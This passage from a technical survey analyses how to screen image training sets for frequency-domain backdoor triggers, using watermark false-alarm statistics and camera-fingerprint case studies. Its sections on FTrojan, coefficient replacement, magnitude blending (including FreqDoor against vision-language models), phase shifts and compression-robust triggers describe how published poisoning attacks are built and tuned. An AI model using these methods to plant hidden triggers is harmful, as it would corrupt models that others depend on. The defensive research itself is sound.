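$$c=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}=\cos\theta$$

$\theta$ is the angle between the carrier and the image's coefficients, treated as vectors in $n$ dimensions. Doubling the image's contrast lengthens its vector but leaves the angle unchanged.

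In 1999, Miller and Bloom derived the exact false-alarm rate of this detector, a result that Tian and colleagues later extended to a related one. They assumed a spherical Gaussian host, meaning that the clean coefficients are independent and normal with mean zero and equal variance. Clean images then point in every direction equally often, and the share of them that exceed a threshold $T$ is a ratio of two integrals:

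$$P_{\text{fa}}=\frac{\int_0^{\arccos T}\sin^{n-2}\theta\,d\theta}{\int_0^{\pi}\sin^{n-2}\theta\,d\theta}$$

The power of the sine measures how many directions lie at each angle from the carrier. In three dimensions, if the carrier points at the north pole of a globe, the directions at angle $\theta$ form a circle of latitude, whose length is proportional to $\sin\theta$. In $n$ dimensions the circle becomes a surface whose size is proportional to $\sin^{n-2}\theta$. The numerator adds up the directions close enough to the carrier to raise an alarm, and the denominator adds up all directions.

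Diamant (2016), in *Computationally Efficient Calculations of Target Performance of the Normalized Matched Filter Detector*, derived the same distribution of angles for underwater sonar, where the noise changes too quickly to estimate its level. *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces* (2021) and Furon, Jégourel and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating the Probability of False Alarm for a Zero-Bit Watermarking Technique*, give a closed form that standard software can evaluate:

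$$P_{\text{fa}}=1-I_{T^2}\!\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac{n-1}{2}\right)$$

Here $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function. This version also counts images that point almost directly away from the carrier, so a screener testing for only one sign of correlation should halve the result.

With 1,000 coefficients, a threshold of 0.15 gives about one false alarm in a million. That threshold corresponds to an angle of 81 degrees, and in 1,000 dimensions nearly all directions are closer to perpendicular than that. A trigger spread evenly over the coefficients reaches the threshold when its standard deviation is about 15% of the host's.

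With four coefficients, the ratio simplifies to $(\theta_T-\sin\theta_T\cos\theta_T)/\pi$, where $\theta_T=\arccos T$. Even a threshold of 0.9, much higher than 0.15, gives $\theta_T=0.451$ and a false-alarm rate of 1.9%. Lowering the rate to one in a million would require a threshold of 0.99986, and to reach it the trigger would have to be about 50 times as large as the picture's own content in those coefficients.

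Tian and colleagues note that the formula holds for any radially symmetric distribution, not just a normal one, because only the direction of the arrow matters. Raw image coefficients have unequal variances, so the screener first has to whiten them, which means rescaling them to equal variance and removing their correlations, as the matched filter does. Gesny and Giboulot had to whiten the outputs of two neural watermark detectors before they could apply the formula.

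### Triggers confined to a few coefficients

The six-cycle sine-wave trigger occupies only one mirrored pair of Fourier coefficients, which amounts to two real numbers ($n=2$). At that size, a normalised correlation threshold of 0.9 flags 14% of clean images. If a trigger occupies a single DCT coefficient, the correlation is always +1 or −1, so half of all clean images get a perfect score.

The protection disappears because dividing by the length discards the amplitude. A clean image is very unlikely to match a pattern over 1,000 coefficients by accident, but a sine wave occupies so few coefficients that the only evidence for it is an unusually large one. The screener therefore has to use the unnormalised output and compare the coefficient's size with its usual range in clean images.

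The normal model is least accurate for the extreme values of a single coefficient. The table shows the effect of setting the threshold at 4.75 standard deviations, where the normal model predicts one false alarm in a million. The coefficients follow the generalised Gaussian distribution that Hernández and colleagues used.

| True distribution of the coefficient | Actual false-alarm rate | False alarms in 50,000 clean images | Threshold needed for one in a million |
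|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ($c=2$) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 4.75 standard deviations |
| Laplacian ($c=1$) | 1 in 1,700 | 30 | 9.3 |
| Heavier tails ($c=1/2$) | 1 in 330 | 150 | 23 |

In the last row, a single-wave trigger would need to be about five times as strong as the normal model predicts. Spreading the same energy over many coefficients largely avoids this problem. For a sum of 1,000 independent coefficients with $c=1/2$ and equal variance, the real false-alarm rate at the same threshold is less than twice the calculated rate.

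Watermark researchers often use the central limit theorem to justify a normal approximation for such sums. Furon and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on it. The approximation is good near the middle of the distribution but can be very bad in the far tail, which is the part that determines a low false-alarm rate.

### Twenty poisoned images among 50,000

The next table assumes that 20 of the 50,000 images in a training set are poisoned, that the trigger has a detectability index of 5, and that the normal model is right. The figure of 20 comes from an attack with an optimised trigger, discussed later.

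| False-alarm rate | Clean images flagged | Poisoned images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 19.9 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 19.4 | 28% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 18.0 | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 11.9 | 99.6% |

Clean images outnumber the 20 poisoned ones by about 2,500 to one. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, fewer than 4% of the flagged images would be poisoned, even if the detector caught all 20. At a rate of one in a million, almost every flagged image is poisoned, but the detector misses a trigger of this strength 40% of the time.

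Whether 500 false alarms matter depends on what the screener does with the flagged images. Deleting them all removes 1% of the clean data and nearly every poisoned image, which may well be worthwhile. Watermark designers insist on lower false-alarm rates than a screener needs to delete suspect images, because a video recorder that stopped 1% of the time would be useless.

It is harder to tell whether anyone has poisoned the set at all. If the false alarms are independent, their number in a clean set varies around 500 with a standard deviation of 22, so 20 extra flags are within the normal variation. At a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, a clean set produces about five flags, with a standard deviation of about two, and another 18 would be obvious.

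### Trying a thousand patterns on every image

A screener who doesn't know the exact trigger may test many candidates. Even a known pattern can require many tests if its position is unknown, since a 32×32 image allows 1,024 cyclic shifts. Testing 1,000 patterns on each of 50,000 images takes 50 million tests. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million per test, that produces about 50 false alarms on average, compared with 0.05 when testing a single pattern.

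By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several tests raises a false alarm is at most the sum of their separate chances. Gesny and Giboulot apply this to *Broken Arrows*, an older watermark whose detector checks 50 secret directions, so they multiply the false-alarm rate by 50. The bound is pessimistic when the candidate patterns resemble each other, because one unusual image tends to set off several false alarms at once.

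To keep the false-alarm rate at one in a million per image, a screener with 1,000 candidates has to set the rate for each test at one in a billion. This raises the threshold from 4.75 to 6.00 standard deviations under the normal model, or from 0.15 to about 0.19 for normalised correlation with 1,000 coefficients. A trigger with an index of 5 is then caught 16% of the time, but making it 25% stronger restores the earlier 60%. Searching 1,000 candidates is therefore practical if the normal model holds. The threshold rises much more with a heavy-tailed coefficient. Under the Laplacian model, the threshold for one coefficient goes from 9.3 to 14.2 standard deviations.

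### Why calculated rates fail on photographs

Most of these calculations treat the coefficients as independent, but in colour images they are not, because an edge usually appears in the red, green and blue channels together. If a trigger adds the same pattern to all three channels, and the detector's outputs for the three channels have a correlation of 0.9, a screener who adds up the outputs as if they were independent underestimates the standard deviation of the total by 40%. A threshold meant to give one false alarm in a million then gives about one in 440.

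Kwitt, Meerwald and Uhl, in *Color-Image Watermarking using Multivariate Power-Exponential Distribution*, tested how much modelling these correlations helps. They put a faint mark (about 46 dB) in nine small colour photographs, using a wavelet transform, which describes an image by short local waves. At a calculated false-alarm rate of one in a million, linear correlation on the brightness channel missed at least 2% of marks in six of the nine photographs, including 97% in one. A detector that modelled both the heavy tails and the correlations between colours missed almost none in any photograph.

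The gain is probably real, but the exact figures may be unreliable. Kwitt and colleagues estimated miss rates as low as $10^{-168}$ by fitting a normal curve to 1,000 test runs. Furon and colleagues criticise this kind of extrapolation into the tail. Like Hernández and colleagues, Kwitt and colleagues varied the carrier but not the photographs.

Differences between classes can be more misleading than a general excess of false alarms, because they can concentrate false alarms under one label, which looks very much like a poisoned target class. Suppose a training set has ten classes of 5,000 clean images each, and the detector's output has a standard deviation of 1 in nine classes and 2 in the tenth, perhaps because the tenth has more texture at the trigger's frequencies. The overall standard deviation is 1.14, so a screener aiming for one false alarm in a million sets the threshold at 5.42.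 That is only 2.71 standard deviations in the tenth class, so about 17 of its images exceed the threshold, while the other nine classes produce essentially no flags.

Separate thresholds for each class would fix this example, but they leave fewer clean images for estimating each one. They also don't help with differences between groups within a class, such as aircraft photographed against open sky and aircraft on the ground.

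Groups of this kind may explain a puzzling result for activation clustering, a standard poison detector. The method splits each class in two according to a trained network's internal responses and flags the smaller group if it is small enough. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) ran it on clean CIFAR-10 images with five networks that differed only in their random seed. It flagged 1,731 images (3.5% of the training set) with one network, 1,499 (3.0%) with another, and none with the other three. On a set of chest X-rays, all five runs produced no false alarms.

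Tamang could not explain the difference but suggested that some networks may have picked up near-duplicates or visual subclasses, which the method then split off. The five runs average a false-alarm rate of 1.3%, which is not representative of any single run. A correlation detector avoids this problem because its output for an image does not depend on the network trained later. But structure in clean data can also look like poisoning to a correlation detector, and the false alarms then come in large groups instead of one at a time.

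Image processing also adds structure. Some JPEG encoders leave a small bias that repeats in every 8×8 block, known as JPEG dimples. In a 32×32 image compressed at that size, this pattern falls on the Fourier coefficients at multiples of four cycles per image. If a 64×64 image is compressed and then halved in width and height, the pattern repeats every four pixels and moves to multiples of eight. Clean images with different processing histories therefore don't share a single distribution of coefficients, and a threshold that suits one source may be wrong for another.

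### What happened to camera fingerprints

Forensic investigators have already run a large trial of using correlation to detect faint patterns in ordinary photographs. Each pixel in a camera's sensor responds slightly more or less strongly to light than it should, and the resulting pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), appears in every picture the camera takes. Investigators estimate the pattern by using a denoising filter to remove the visible content from many of the camera's pictures, then combining what remains. They correlate this estimate, called the camera's fingerprint, with the residual noise of a picture of unknown origin.

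The usual score is the peak-to-correlation energy, or PCE:

$$\text{PCE}=\frac{\rho(s_{\text{peak}})^2}{\text{average of }\rho(s)^2\text{ over other shifts } s}$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the correlation when one pattern is shifted by $s$ against the other. Investigators generally treat a score above 60 as a match. If the correlations were normally distributed, 60 would correspond to 7.7 standard deviations, and one comparison at a fixed alignment would exceed it by chance about once in $10^{14}$ tries. According to Butora and Bas (2024), in *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution*, a benchmark on a million images in 2009 found a rate of $2.4\times10^{-5}$. This was low enough for practical work but more than a billion times the rate that the normal model gives.

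Some newer cameras exceeded even the measured false-alarm rate. Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification*, collected more than 33,000 photographs from Flickr, taken with 45 smartphone models and 25 other cameras. They compared each camera fingerprint with other users' pictures from the same model, so every match was false. Many models had no false matches or almost none, but the rate was 8.5% for the iPhone 11 Pro, 28.6% for the Huawei P20 Pro and 99.2% for the Fujifilm X-T30. On the Huawei Mate 20 Pro, the rate also varied with the resolution setting, from 27.4% at 20 megapixels to zero at 40.

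A higher threshold would not have solved the problem, because the false matches often scored above the median for true ones. Iuliani and colleagues doubted that investigators could calculate a reliable Neyman–Pearson threshold even with pictures from many cameras of the same model. The clean images shared a real pattern with the fingerprint, so the difficulty was not an underestimate of random variation.

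### Innocent patterns that repeat

Butora and Bas traced one of these patterns to Adobe software. They examined pictures from seven Leica Q2 cameras, and pictures from five of them produced false matches. The metadata for all five mentioned Adobe Lightroom or Photoshop. When they processed a uniform image in Lightroom, the output contained a faint pattern that repeated every 128 pixels in both directions. Adobe told them that its software adds the pattern as dither, which prevents visible bands in smooth areas such as skies. The software has added it since at least 2014.

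Butora and Bas compare the pattern to a public watermark. It also looks much like a fixed trigger, because software adds nearly the same faint signal to many unrelated pictures. The resemblance is imperfect, since rounding and JPEG compression alter the pattern and different processors change it by about 10%. After Butora and Bas estimated the pattern and removed it, the false matches disappeared.

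Phones also leave patterns in images. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) describes diagonal patterns shared by several Galaxy models, which cause false matches in processed photographs but not in raw ones. Apple's portrait mode adds a synthetic pattern when it blurs the background.

Images from AI generators can also cause false alarms. Klier and Baier (2026), in *Boon or Bane*, compared 150 generated images with the fingerprints of 22 smartphones. At the usual threshold of 60, every ChatGPT 5 image matched every phone, and 61% of the comparisons with Adobe Firefly images gave a false match. An anomaly in the corner of the generated images caused the false matches, which all disappeared when Klier and Baier used only the central 512×512 pixels.

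But cropping did not remove the generators' own patterns. When Klier and Baier made a fingerprint from three cropped ChatGPT images, other cropped images generated at the same resolution had a median score of about 85,000. ChatGPT images generated at a different resolution scored about 22, no higher than ordinary phone pictures. A screener looking for repeated patterns could therefore find several unrelated ones from a single generator.

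Some repeated signals are deliberate. Gesny and Giboulot point to rules in the European Union and China that require AI-generated content to be identifiable, and watermarking is one of the main ways to comply. Anyone who collects images from the web will also pick up these watermarks.

These patterns matter most for a blind screen, which looks for any repeated signal. A detector for one known trigger reacts to an innocent pattern only as far as the pattern overlaps the trigger. A blind screen can detect the innocent pattern without any such overlap, and will probably find it before the trigger. If a tenth of a 50,000-image set has passed through Lightroom, the dither pattern is in 5,000 pictures, while a rare trigger may be in 20. Class labels do not always distinguish the two, because an innocent pattern can also be concentrated in one class, for example when most of that class's pictures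 come from a single stock-photo agency that edits in Lightroom.

Small images are partly protected from false alarms because downscaling can remove the Adobe pattern. Reducing a 4,096-pixel photograph to 32 pixels by simple averaging turns each 128-pixel tile of the pattern into a single pixel, so the pattern becomes a constant. Cropping a 224-pixel square from the full-size photograph leaves the pattern intact.

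### Measuring the rate instead of calculating it

In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) tested 30 recent phones and found that holding false matches to 5% required thresholds between 213 and 2,652, depending on the model and software version, instead of the usual 60. To reduce the effect of patterns that phones share, they scored each picture against the fingerprints of other phones with the same model and software, and subtracted the average from the score for the phone in question. At 5% false alarms, this raised the detection rate from 11% to 94% for the iPhone 17 Pro Max with one version of its software, but only from 51% to 60% for the Google Pixel 10 Pro.

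A screener could try the same with control patterns, subtracting an image's average score on them from its score on the suspected trigger, but choosing the controls is difficult. PCE already compares the correlation at the peak with the correlation at other shifts. This did not prevent the false matches, because the shared pattern lines up at the same position as the fingerprint. Loison and colleagues succeeded because their controls also contained the shared pattern. They knew which phone and software had produced each picture, which a screener with a scraped collection often won't know.

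The more general remedy is to run the detector on trusted clean images and count the false alarms. This requires no assumptions about tails, correlations or classes, but the number of images limits how low a rate the screener can verify. Furon and colleagues put the relative error of the count at about $1/\sqrt{P_{\text{fa}}\,m}$ for $m$ independent images. With 10,000 clean images, a rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms and an error of about 10%. A rate of one in a million will usually produce none, and from a count of zero the screener can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. A rate just under that limit would still produce about 15 false alarms in a set of 50,000.

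Furon and colleagues devised a faster way to estimate very low false-alarm rates. It starts with random vectors, keeps those with the highest scores, varies them slightly and repeats with a higher threshold each time. In a test with 20 coefficients, they estimated a false-alarm rate of $4.7\times10^{-11}$ to within about 20% using roughly a million trials, where direct counting would have needed more than two trillion. Because the method generates its vectors from a statistical model of clean images, it can check a calculation based on that model but not whether real photographs fit the model.

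A screener with 10,000 trusted images can reasonably aim for a false-alarm rate of about one in 1,000, and can confirm it to within about a third by counting the false alarms among those images. At that rate, screening a set of 50,000 would discard about 50 clean images along with the poisoned ones. The trusted images must come from the same mixture of cameras, software and generators as the suspect set, because the count will miss false alarms caused by patterns that appear only in the suspect set.

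## What frequency-domain triggers add to an image

The detection rate, unlike the false-alarm rate, depends on what the attacker adds. A correlation detector works best if every poisoned image contains the same added signal. Some published triggers add exactly the same signal to every image. Others compute the signal from each image, so it varies, but most of these still leave something constant that a different test could find.

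### A fixed pattern in the colour channels

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, designed a fixed trigger called FTrojan. They converted each image from red, green and blue to one brightness channel (Y) and two colour channels (U and V), because people notice small changes in colour less than changes in brightness. They then raised two DCT coefficients in each colour channel by a fixed amount $m$. In a 32×32 image, the signal added to each colour channel is

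$$s(p,q)=m\left[b_{15,15}(p,q)+b_{31,31}(p,q)\right]$$

where $b_{k,l}$ is the DCT wave with $k$ half-cycles from top to bottom and $l$ from left to right, including its weights. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the image. As Wang and colleagues point out, the trigger amounts to a fixed set of pixel values, which an attacker can add without computing another DCT.

FTrojan is therefore an additive watermark with a very narrow carrier, which is nonzero in only four of the 3,072 coefficients of a 32×32 colour image. As with the sine-wave trigger, a detector has to rely on how large these four coefficients are. The carrier is wider in larger images. Wang and colleagues divided 224×224 images into 49 blocks and added the same four-coefficient pattern to each, altering 196 coefficients in total. If the blocks vary equally and independently in clean images, the detectability index for the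 whole image is seven times that of a single block.

On CIFAR-10, $m$ was 30, so the two waves together change a colour value by at most 3.75 levels. Converting back to red, green and blue roughly doubles the change in the blue channel. With 5% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.97% of the time at a PSNR of 40.9 dB, and accuracy on clean images fell from 87.12% to 86.05%. A poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 50 images, was already enough for a high success rate. (The team's 2022 conference paper, *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, gives the same results.)

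Wang and colleagues also moved the trigger to other frequencies while keeping its strength the same. The table shows the attack success rate for positions along the DCT diagonal on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs.

| Position of the altered coefficient | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 70.85% | 44.71% |
| (8, 8) | 13.72% | 77.11% |
| (12, 12) | 90.36% | 96.65% |
| (20, 20) | 99.71% | 95.21% |
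| (28, 28) | 99.94% | 98.73% |

Triggers at high frequencies worked best, probably because clean images vary less there. A matched filter gives high frequencies more weight for the same reason. The dip at (8, 8) on CIFAR-10 does not fit this explanation, and it does not appear on the traffic signs. The overall trend still helps a screener, because an attacker who wants a faint trigger has a reason to put it where a matched filter works best. Generic outlier tests on the DCT coefficients did hardly better than chance against FTrojan, but those tests did not use the trigger's pattern.

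Clipping can alter even a fixed trigger when it is added to an image. Where the image is already at the maximum brightness of 255, clipping removes the upward half of the pattern, and with it about half of the correlation. The clean-label version of FTrojan departs further from a fixed addition, because it also changes each image differently. Wang and colleagues raised $m$ to 50 and first gave each image an adversarial perturbation, a small change calculated to mislead a classifier, so that the network would rely more on the trigger. This version succeeded 97.69% of the time on CIFAR-10. Its poisoned images have the form $x+\delta(x)+s$, where $\delta(x)$ is the perturbation and $s$ is the trigger. A detector for $s$ still has a fixed carrier, but $\delta(x)$ adds to the noise.

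### Coefficients replaced with a target value

Some attackers replace a coefficient instead of adding to it. If $C(u,v)$ is the target value and $F(u,v)$ the image's own coefficient, the added signal at the chosen frequencies is

$$S(u,v)=C(u,v)-F(u,v)$$

and it is zero elsewhere. The signal depends on the image, so no single carrier describes it.

Hammoud and Ghanem, in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, used this rule in the DFT. To choose the frequencies, they added one faint wave at a time to a batch of images, counted the mistakes a clean network made, and picked the waves that caused the most. The attack succeeded 99.44% of the time with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, 72.31% with 0.2%, and only 1.54% with 0.1%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the most sensitive frequencies gave a success rate of 87.74% at 1% poisoning, compared with 54%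 and 57% for two random selections.

This attack assumes that the victim has outsourced the training, so the attacker has the data and knows the network's design. The attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (Yue, Liang and colleagues, 2022) needs access only to the data. It replaces DCT coefficients and leaves the labels correct. It uses frequencies that survive filtering and where clean images vary most, to make the added pattern differ as much as possible between images and escape defences that look for a fixed pattern. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded 95.56% of the time, but the PSNR was only 24.1 dB.

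The variation does not help the attacker against a screener who looks at the spectrum. A screener never sees the added signal by itself, only the finished coefficient, which is

$$F(u,v)+\left[C(u,v)-F(u,v)\right]=C(u,v)$$

Every poisoned image therefore has the same value at the chosen frequencies, apart from rounding and clipping. The added signal varies from image to image because it cancels each image's own content at those frequencies, and that content is the noise that normally hides a watermark.

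A correlation detector does not make good use of this. Suppose an attacker sets nine independent coefficients to values half a standard deviation above their clean averages. The detectability index is $0.5\times\sqrt9=1.5$, and because the poisoned coefficients do not vary, the detector's output is always 1.5 standard deviations above its clean average. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations, so the detector misses every poisoned image. If the target values were two standard deviations above average, the index would be 6 and the detector would catch every poisoned image.

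Simply testing whether the coefficients equal their target values works much better. If a coefficient has a standard deviation of 10 across clean images, the normal model puts it within 1 of any given value in at most 8% of them. The probability that ten independent coefficients are all that close to their targets is at most about one in a hundred billion. Hammoud and Ghanem argue that inspecting the Fourier transforms may fail because the attacker can choose any values. Their argument is fair for a screener who looks at one image without knowing the values, but when many poisoned images share the same values, the repetition is suspicious even if each value is ordinary.

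### Blended magnitudes

Other triggers change the magnitudes of the DFT coefficients and keep the phases, which hold most of the information about where edges and shapes are. *FIBA* (2021) introduced this design for medical images, using a second picture as the source of the trigger. *FreqDoor*, from September 2026, applies it to vision-language models. Let $A$ and $\varphi$ be the magnitude and phase of one of the image's coefficients, and let $A_s$ be the magnitude of the source picture at the same frequency. The attacker replaces $A$ with $(1-\alpha)A+\alpha A_s$ in a selected band, so the added signal there is

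$$S=\alpha\,(A_s-A)\,e^{i\varphi}$$

The size and phase of the added signal both depend on the image. Phases at most frequencies are close to random from one photograph to the next, because moving an object by a few pixels changes them completely. For a wave with eight cycles across a 32-pixel image, a shift of one pixel changes the phase by 90 degrees. The added signals therefore vary widely in phase and largely cancel when averaged across images, so correlating the pixels with a fixed pattern would reveal little.

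The magnitudes do have a carrier. Suppose clean images have an average magnitude of 100 at some frequency, with a standard deviation of 50, and the source picture has 150. With $\alpha=0.15$, an image at 60 moves up to 73.5 and one at 250 moves down to 235. Individual images move by different amounts, but the average rises by 7.5, or 0.15 standard deviations, in every set of images that the attacker blends with this source. A typical source picture differs from the average by about one standard deviation at each frequency, so with $N$ independent magnitudes in the band, the detectability index is roughly $\alpha\sqrt N$, or 3 for 400 magnitudes.

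This resembles the result for multiplicative watermarks, and the index again does not depend on whether the frequencies are low or high. But magnitudes at different frequencies are not independent, since a high-contrast photograph has large magnitudes at almost every frequency. If the source picture differs from the average mainly in its contrast, the poisoned images will be hard to distinguish from ordinary high-contrast ones. The carrier also changes if the attacker uses several source pictures.

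Blending works less well than adding a wave, and it is more visible. When Hammoud and Ghanem tested the FIBA method on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 95.06% of the time at 5% poisoning, with a PSNR of 19.4 dB. *FreqDoor* reports success rates of 98.4% to 99.8% for three vision-language models captioning photographs from Flickr8k, a small collection, and 54.5% to 89.3% on the more varied COCO collection. Its attacker fine-tunes the model on a mixture in which 40% of the examples contain the trigger. These figures therefore do not show that the trigger would work at low poisoning rates, such as when a screener is looking for a few altered images in a supplier's data.

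In the same experiments, a stronger blend raised the attack's success rate but lowered the PSNR. At $\alpha=0.05$, the PSNR was about 33 dB and the attack succeeded 20% to 32% of the time. At $\alpha=0.15$, the PSNR was 27.7 dB and the attack succeeded 47% to 90% of the time. A trigger restricted to low frequencies still worked in just over half of the cases, while one restricted to middle or high frequencies worked in 4% at most.

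These results look opposite to FTrojan's because the two experiments measured different things. Wang and colleagues trained a new network for each frequency and kept the trigger strength constant. *FreqDoor* changed the trigger only at test time, on models that had already learned the full trigger. In addition, blending changes each magnitude in proportion to a difference between two pictures, which is tiny at high frequencies because pictures have little energy there. The PSNR of 47.7 dB for the high band confirms that blending there hardly altered the image.

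*SFIBA* (2025) blends magnitudes within small blocks of an image by mixing the singular values of the spectrum, which give the strengths of the main patterns in a matrix. It keeps the clean image's phase. If the patterns still come from the clean block, mixing their strengths changes the magnitudes differently in each image, so a single magnitude carrier would describe the trigger poorly.

### Shifted phases

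*Phase Shift-Based Covert Backdoor Attack Strategy in Deep Neural Networks* takes the opposite approach and keeps the magnitudes. Its trigger rotates the phase of selected coefficients in the two colour channels, leaving the brightness channel alone. If the rotation is $\psi$, the added signal is

$$S(u,v)=F(u,v)\left(e^{i\psi}-1\right)$$

with the opposite rotation at the mirrored frequency, so that the pixels remain real numbers. The attacker also discards any image in which a learned measure of visual similarity finds too large a change. The attack succeeded 99.33% of the time on CIFAR-10, and about 99% of the time on traffic signs with 2% of the training set poisoned. The same experiments tested FTrojan on a more modern network than the one Wang and colleagues used in 2021. It still succeeded 99.26% of the time on CIFAR-10.

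A phase shift is the hardest of these triggers to describe with a carrier. If the phases in clean images are spread evenly around the circle, they remain spread evenly after a constant rotation. The magnitudes have not changed either. Each altered coefficient, taken alone, then has exactly the same distribution in clean and poisoned images, and no threshold on it can separate them. (An attacker who set the phase to a constant, instead of rotating it by a constant, would leave a fixed direction that a correlation detector could find.)

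The network is most plausibly learning from the relationship between coefficients. An edge usually appears at the same place in the brightness and colour channels, so their phases tend to agree. Rotating the colour phases by $\psi$ shifts the phase difference between the channels by $\psi$ in every poisoned image. In principle, a detector could test that difference by multiplying each colour coefficient by the complex conjugate of the matching brightness coefficient and looking for an unusual average angle. But this test would correlate parts of the same image, so the false-alarm calculations for a known carrier would not apply.

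### What compression does before the screener sees the image

Most attack experiments train directly on the altered pixels, but real datasets are usually shared as compressed files, and compression can remove a trigger. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, compressed and decompressed every image, clean and poisoned, before training. FTrojan's success rate on CIFAR-10 was then 10.7% to 12.5% across four networks with a neural codec, and about 11% with JPEG. Since a clean model assigns about a tenth of CIFAR-10 images to any one class, the trigger may have had almost no effect. On traffic signs, the rates ranged from 14% to 31%.

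JPEG causes the loss by rounding each DCT coefficient in its 8×8 blocks to a multiple of a fixed step. One of FTrojan's waves has an energy of $30^2=900$ spread over the 16 blocks of a 32×32 channel, or about 56 per block, which is enough to change one coefficient by about 7.5. At a quality setting of 75, the standard JPEG tables use a step of about 50 for most colour coefficients, so a coefficient near zero still rounds to zero after a change of 7.5.

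Many encoders also halve the resolution of the colour channels first. Averaging pixels in groups of four almost completely removes the wave at (31, 31) and cuts the one at (15, 15) to about 55% of its strength. Wang and colleagues chose the colour channels because people are less sensitive to changes there, which is also why JPEG discards colour detail.

Watermark designers plan for damage to the image, so Cox and his co-inventors put their mark in an image's largest coefficients. Trigger designers have mostly optimised for invisibility and attack success on undamaged images, and their triggers tend to occupy the high frequencies that the watermark designers avoided.

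Low-frequency triggers survive blurring better than high-frequency ones, but they change the image more. Yue and colleagues compared versions of their trigger by passing the test images through a Gaussian filter, a standard blur. The success rate of their preferred version, at fairly low frequencies, fell from 91.0% to 86.1%. A version at the highest frequencies fell from 97.2% to 4.3%, although it changed the image much less (a PSNR of 31.2 dB, compared with 24.1 dB). *FreqDoor*'s trigger is also strongest at low frequencies. JPEG compression of the test images reduced its success rate on Flickr8k from 99.6% to 64.0% for one model, BLIP-2. Blurring reduced it to 75.9% for a second model but to 8.5% for a third, so survival also depends on the network.

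Attackers can also prepare for compression. When Hammoud and Ghanem included compressed versions of the images in training, their trigger succeeded 96.48% of the time at 1% poisoning. Li and colleagues considered an attacker who cannot influence training but produces the compressed files. Some codecs can allocate more of a file's data to selected parts of a picture. Li and colleagues allocated more to the parts where the trigger had most of its high-frequency content, which raised FTrojan's success on CIFAR-10 from 12.5% to 94.9%.

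This repair was fragile. On traffic signs, one more round of JPEG at quality 75 cut the repaired trigger's success rate from 89.3% to 17.9%. A checkerboard trigger that Li and colleagues built into the compression itself still succeeded 88.9% or 95.7% of the time, depending on the size of its squares. Another trigger, which they optimised to survive one particular neural codec, succeeded 67.5% of the time after that codec but only 11.1% after a different one. An attacker therefore needs a fairly good idea of how the images will be compressed before they reach the victim.

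### Filtering instead of screening

If compression and blurring disable many triggers, a defender could filter the whole training set instead of trying to detect poisoned images. Wang and colleagues tested this against FTrojan with three filters: a Gaussian blur; a Wiener filter, which smooths less where the picture has more detail; and BM3D, a stronger denoising method that compares similar patches. The table gives the results for each filter at its mildest setting.

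| Filter | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | GTSRB accuracy | GTSRB attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.05% | 99.97% | 96.63% | 99.25% |
| Gaussian | 69.72% | 26.38% | 90.81% | 8.45% |
| Wiener | 70.24% | 9.16% | 92.87% | 3.54% |
| BM3D | 82.34% | 15.84% | 92.31% | 4.42% |

Every filter disabled most of the backdoor but also made the classifier less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the two simpler filters lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points, and BM3D lowered it by almost 4. A blur over 3×3 pixels removes a lot from a picture only 32 pixels wide, so the loss may be smaller for large photographs. Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they recompressed images of traffic signs. JPEG at quality 50 lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points, and their checkerboard triggers still worked more than 70% of the time.

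A screen that discards one clean image in 1,000 and leaves the rest unchanged should hardly affect accuracy. Filtering, however, needs no knowledge of the trigger. It also works on phase shifts and other triggers for which a correlation detector has no carrier, if those triggers depend on fine detail.

### Screening the images that the network will receive

A screener who tests images after compressing or resizing them runs the detector on the same images the network will train on. Testing earlier may flag triggers that compression or resizing would have removed. Those triggers cannot plant a backdoor, so missing them does no harm.

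A trigger that processing has weakened but not removed is difficult to screen for. The detectability index falls in proportion to the trigger's strength, but a network can still learn the weakened trigger by training for longer, as it did with the weakened DFT trigger of Liu, Wang and colleagues. Cutting a trigger to a tenth of its strength would reduce the index from 10, which is almost impossible to miss, to 1, which a detector usually misses at a 1% false-alarm rate.

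Processing also changes the shape of the carrier. Suppose that halving the colour resolution has removed FTrojan's wave at (31, 31) and left a weaker one at (15, 15). A screener who still looks for both waves adds noise from two coefficients that no longer contain the trigger. If all four coefficients vary equally in clean images, the original carrier has a correlation of 0.71 with what remains, and the index is 29% lower than it could be. The screener can correct for this by putting the known pattern through the same compression and resizing as the training images. Because rounding affects each picture differently, it is better to add the pattern to a number of clean images and average the change.

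## Screening when the trigger's pattern is known

A screener who knows the trigger is in almost the same position as the owner of a watermark. FTrojan is the most favourable example for this screening because it adds the same amount to the same four DCT coefficients of every small colour image. If screening fails on FTrojan, it is unlikely to work on triggers that vary.

### A worked example

FTrojan raises $m=4$ coefficients by $A=30$ each, two in each colour channel. The detector subtracts each coefficient's average in clean images and adds up the four results. Suppose that each coefficient has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in clean images and that the four vary independently. The detectability index is then

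$$d=\frac{A\sqrt m}{\sigma}=\frac{60}{\sigma}$$

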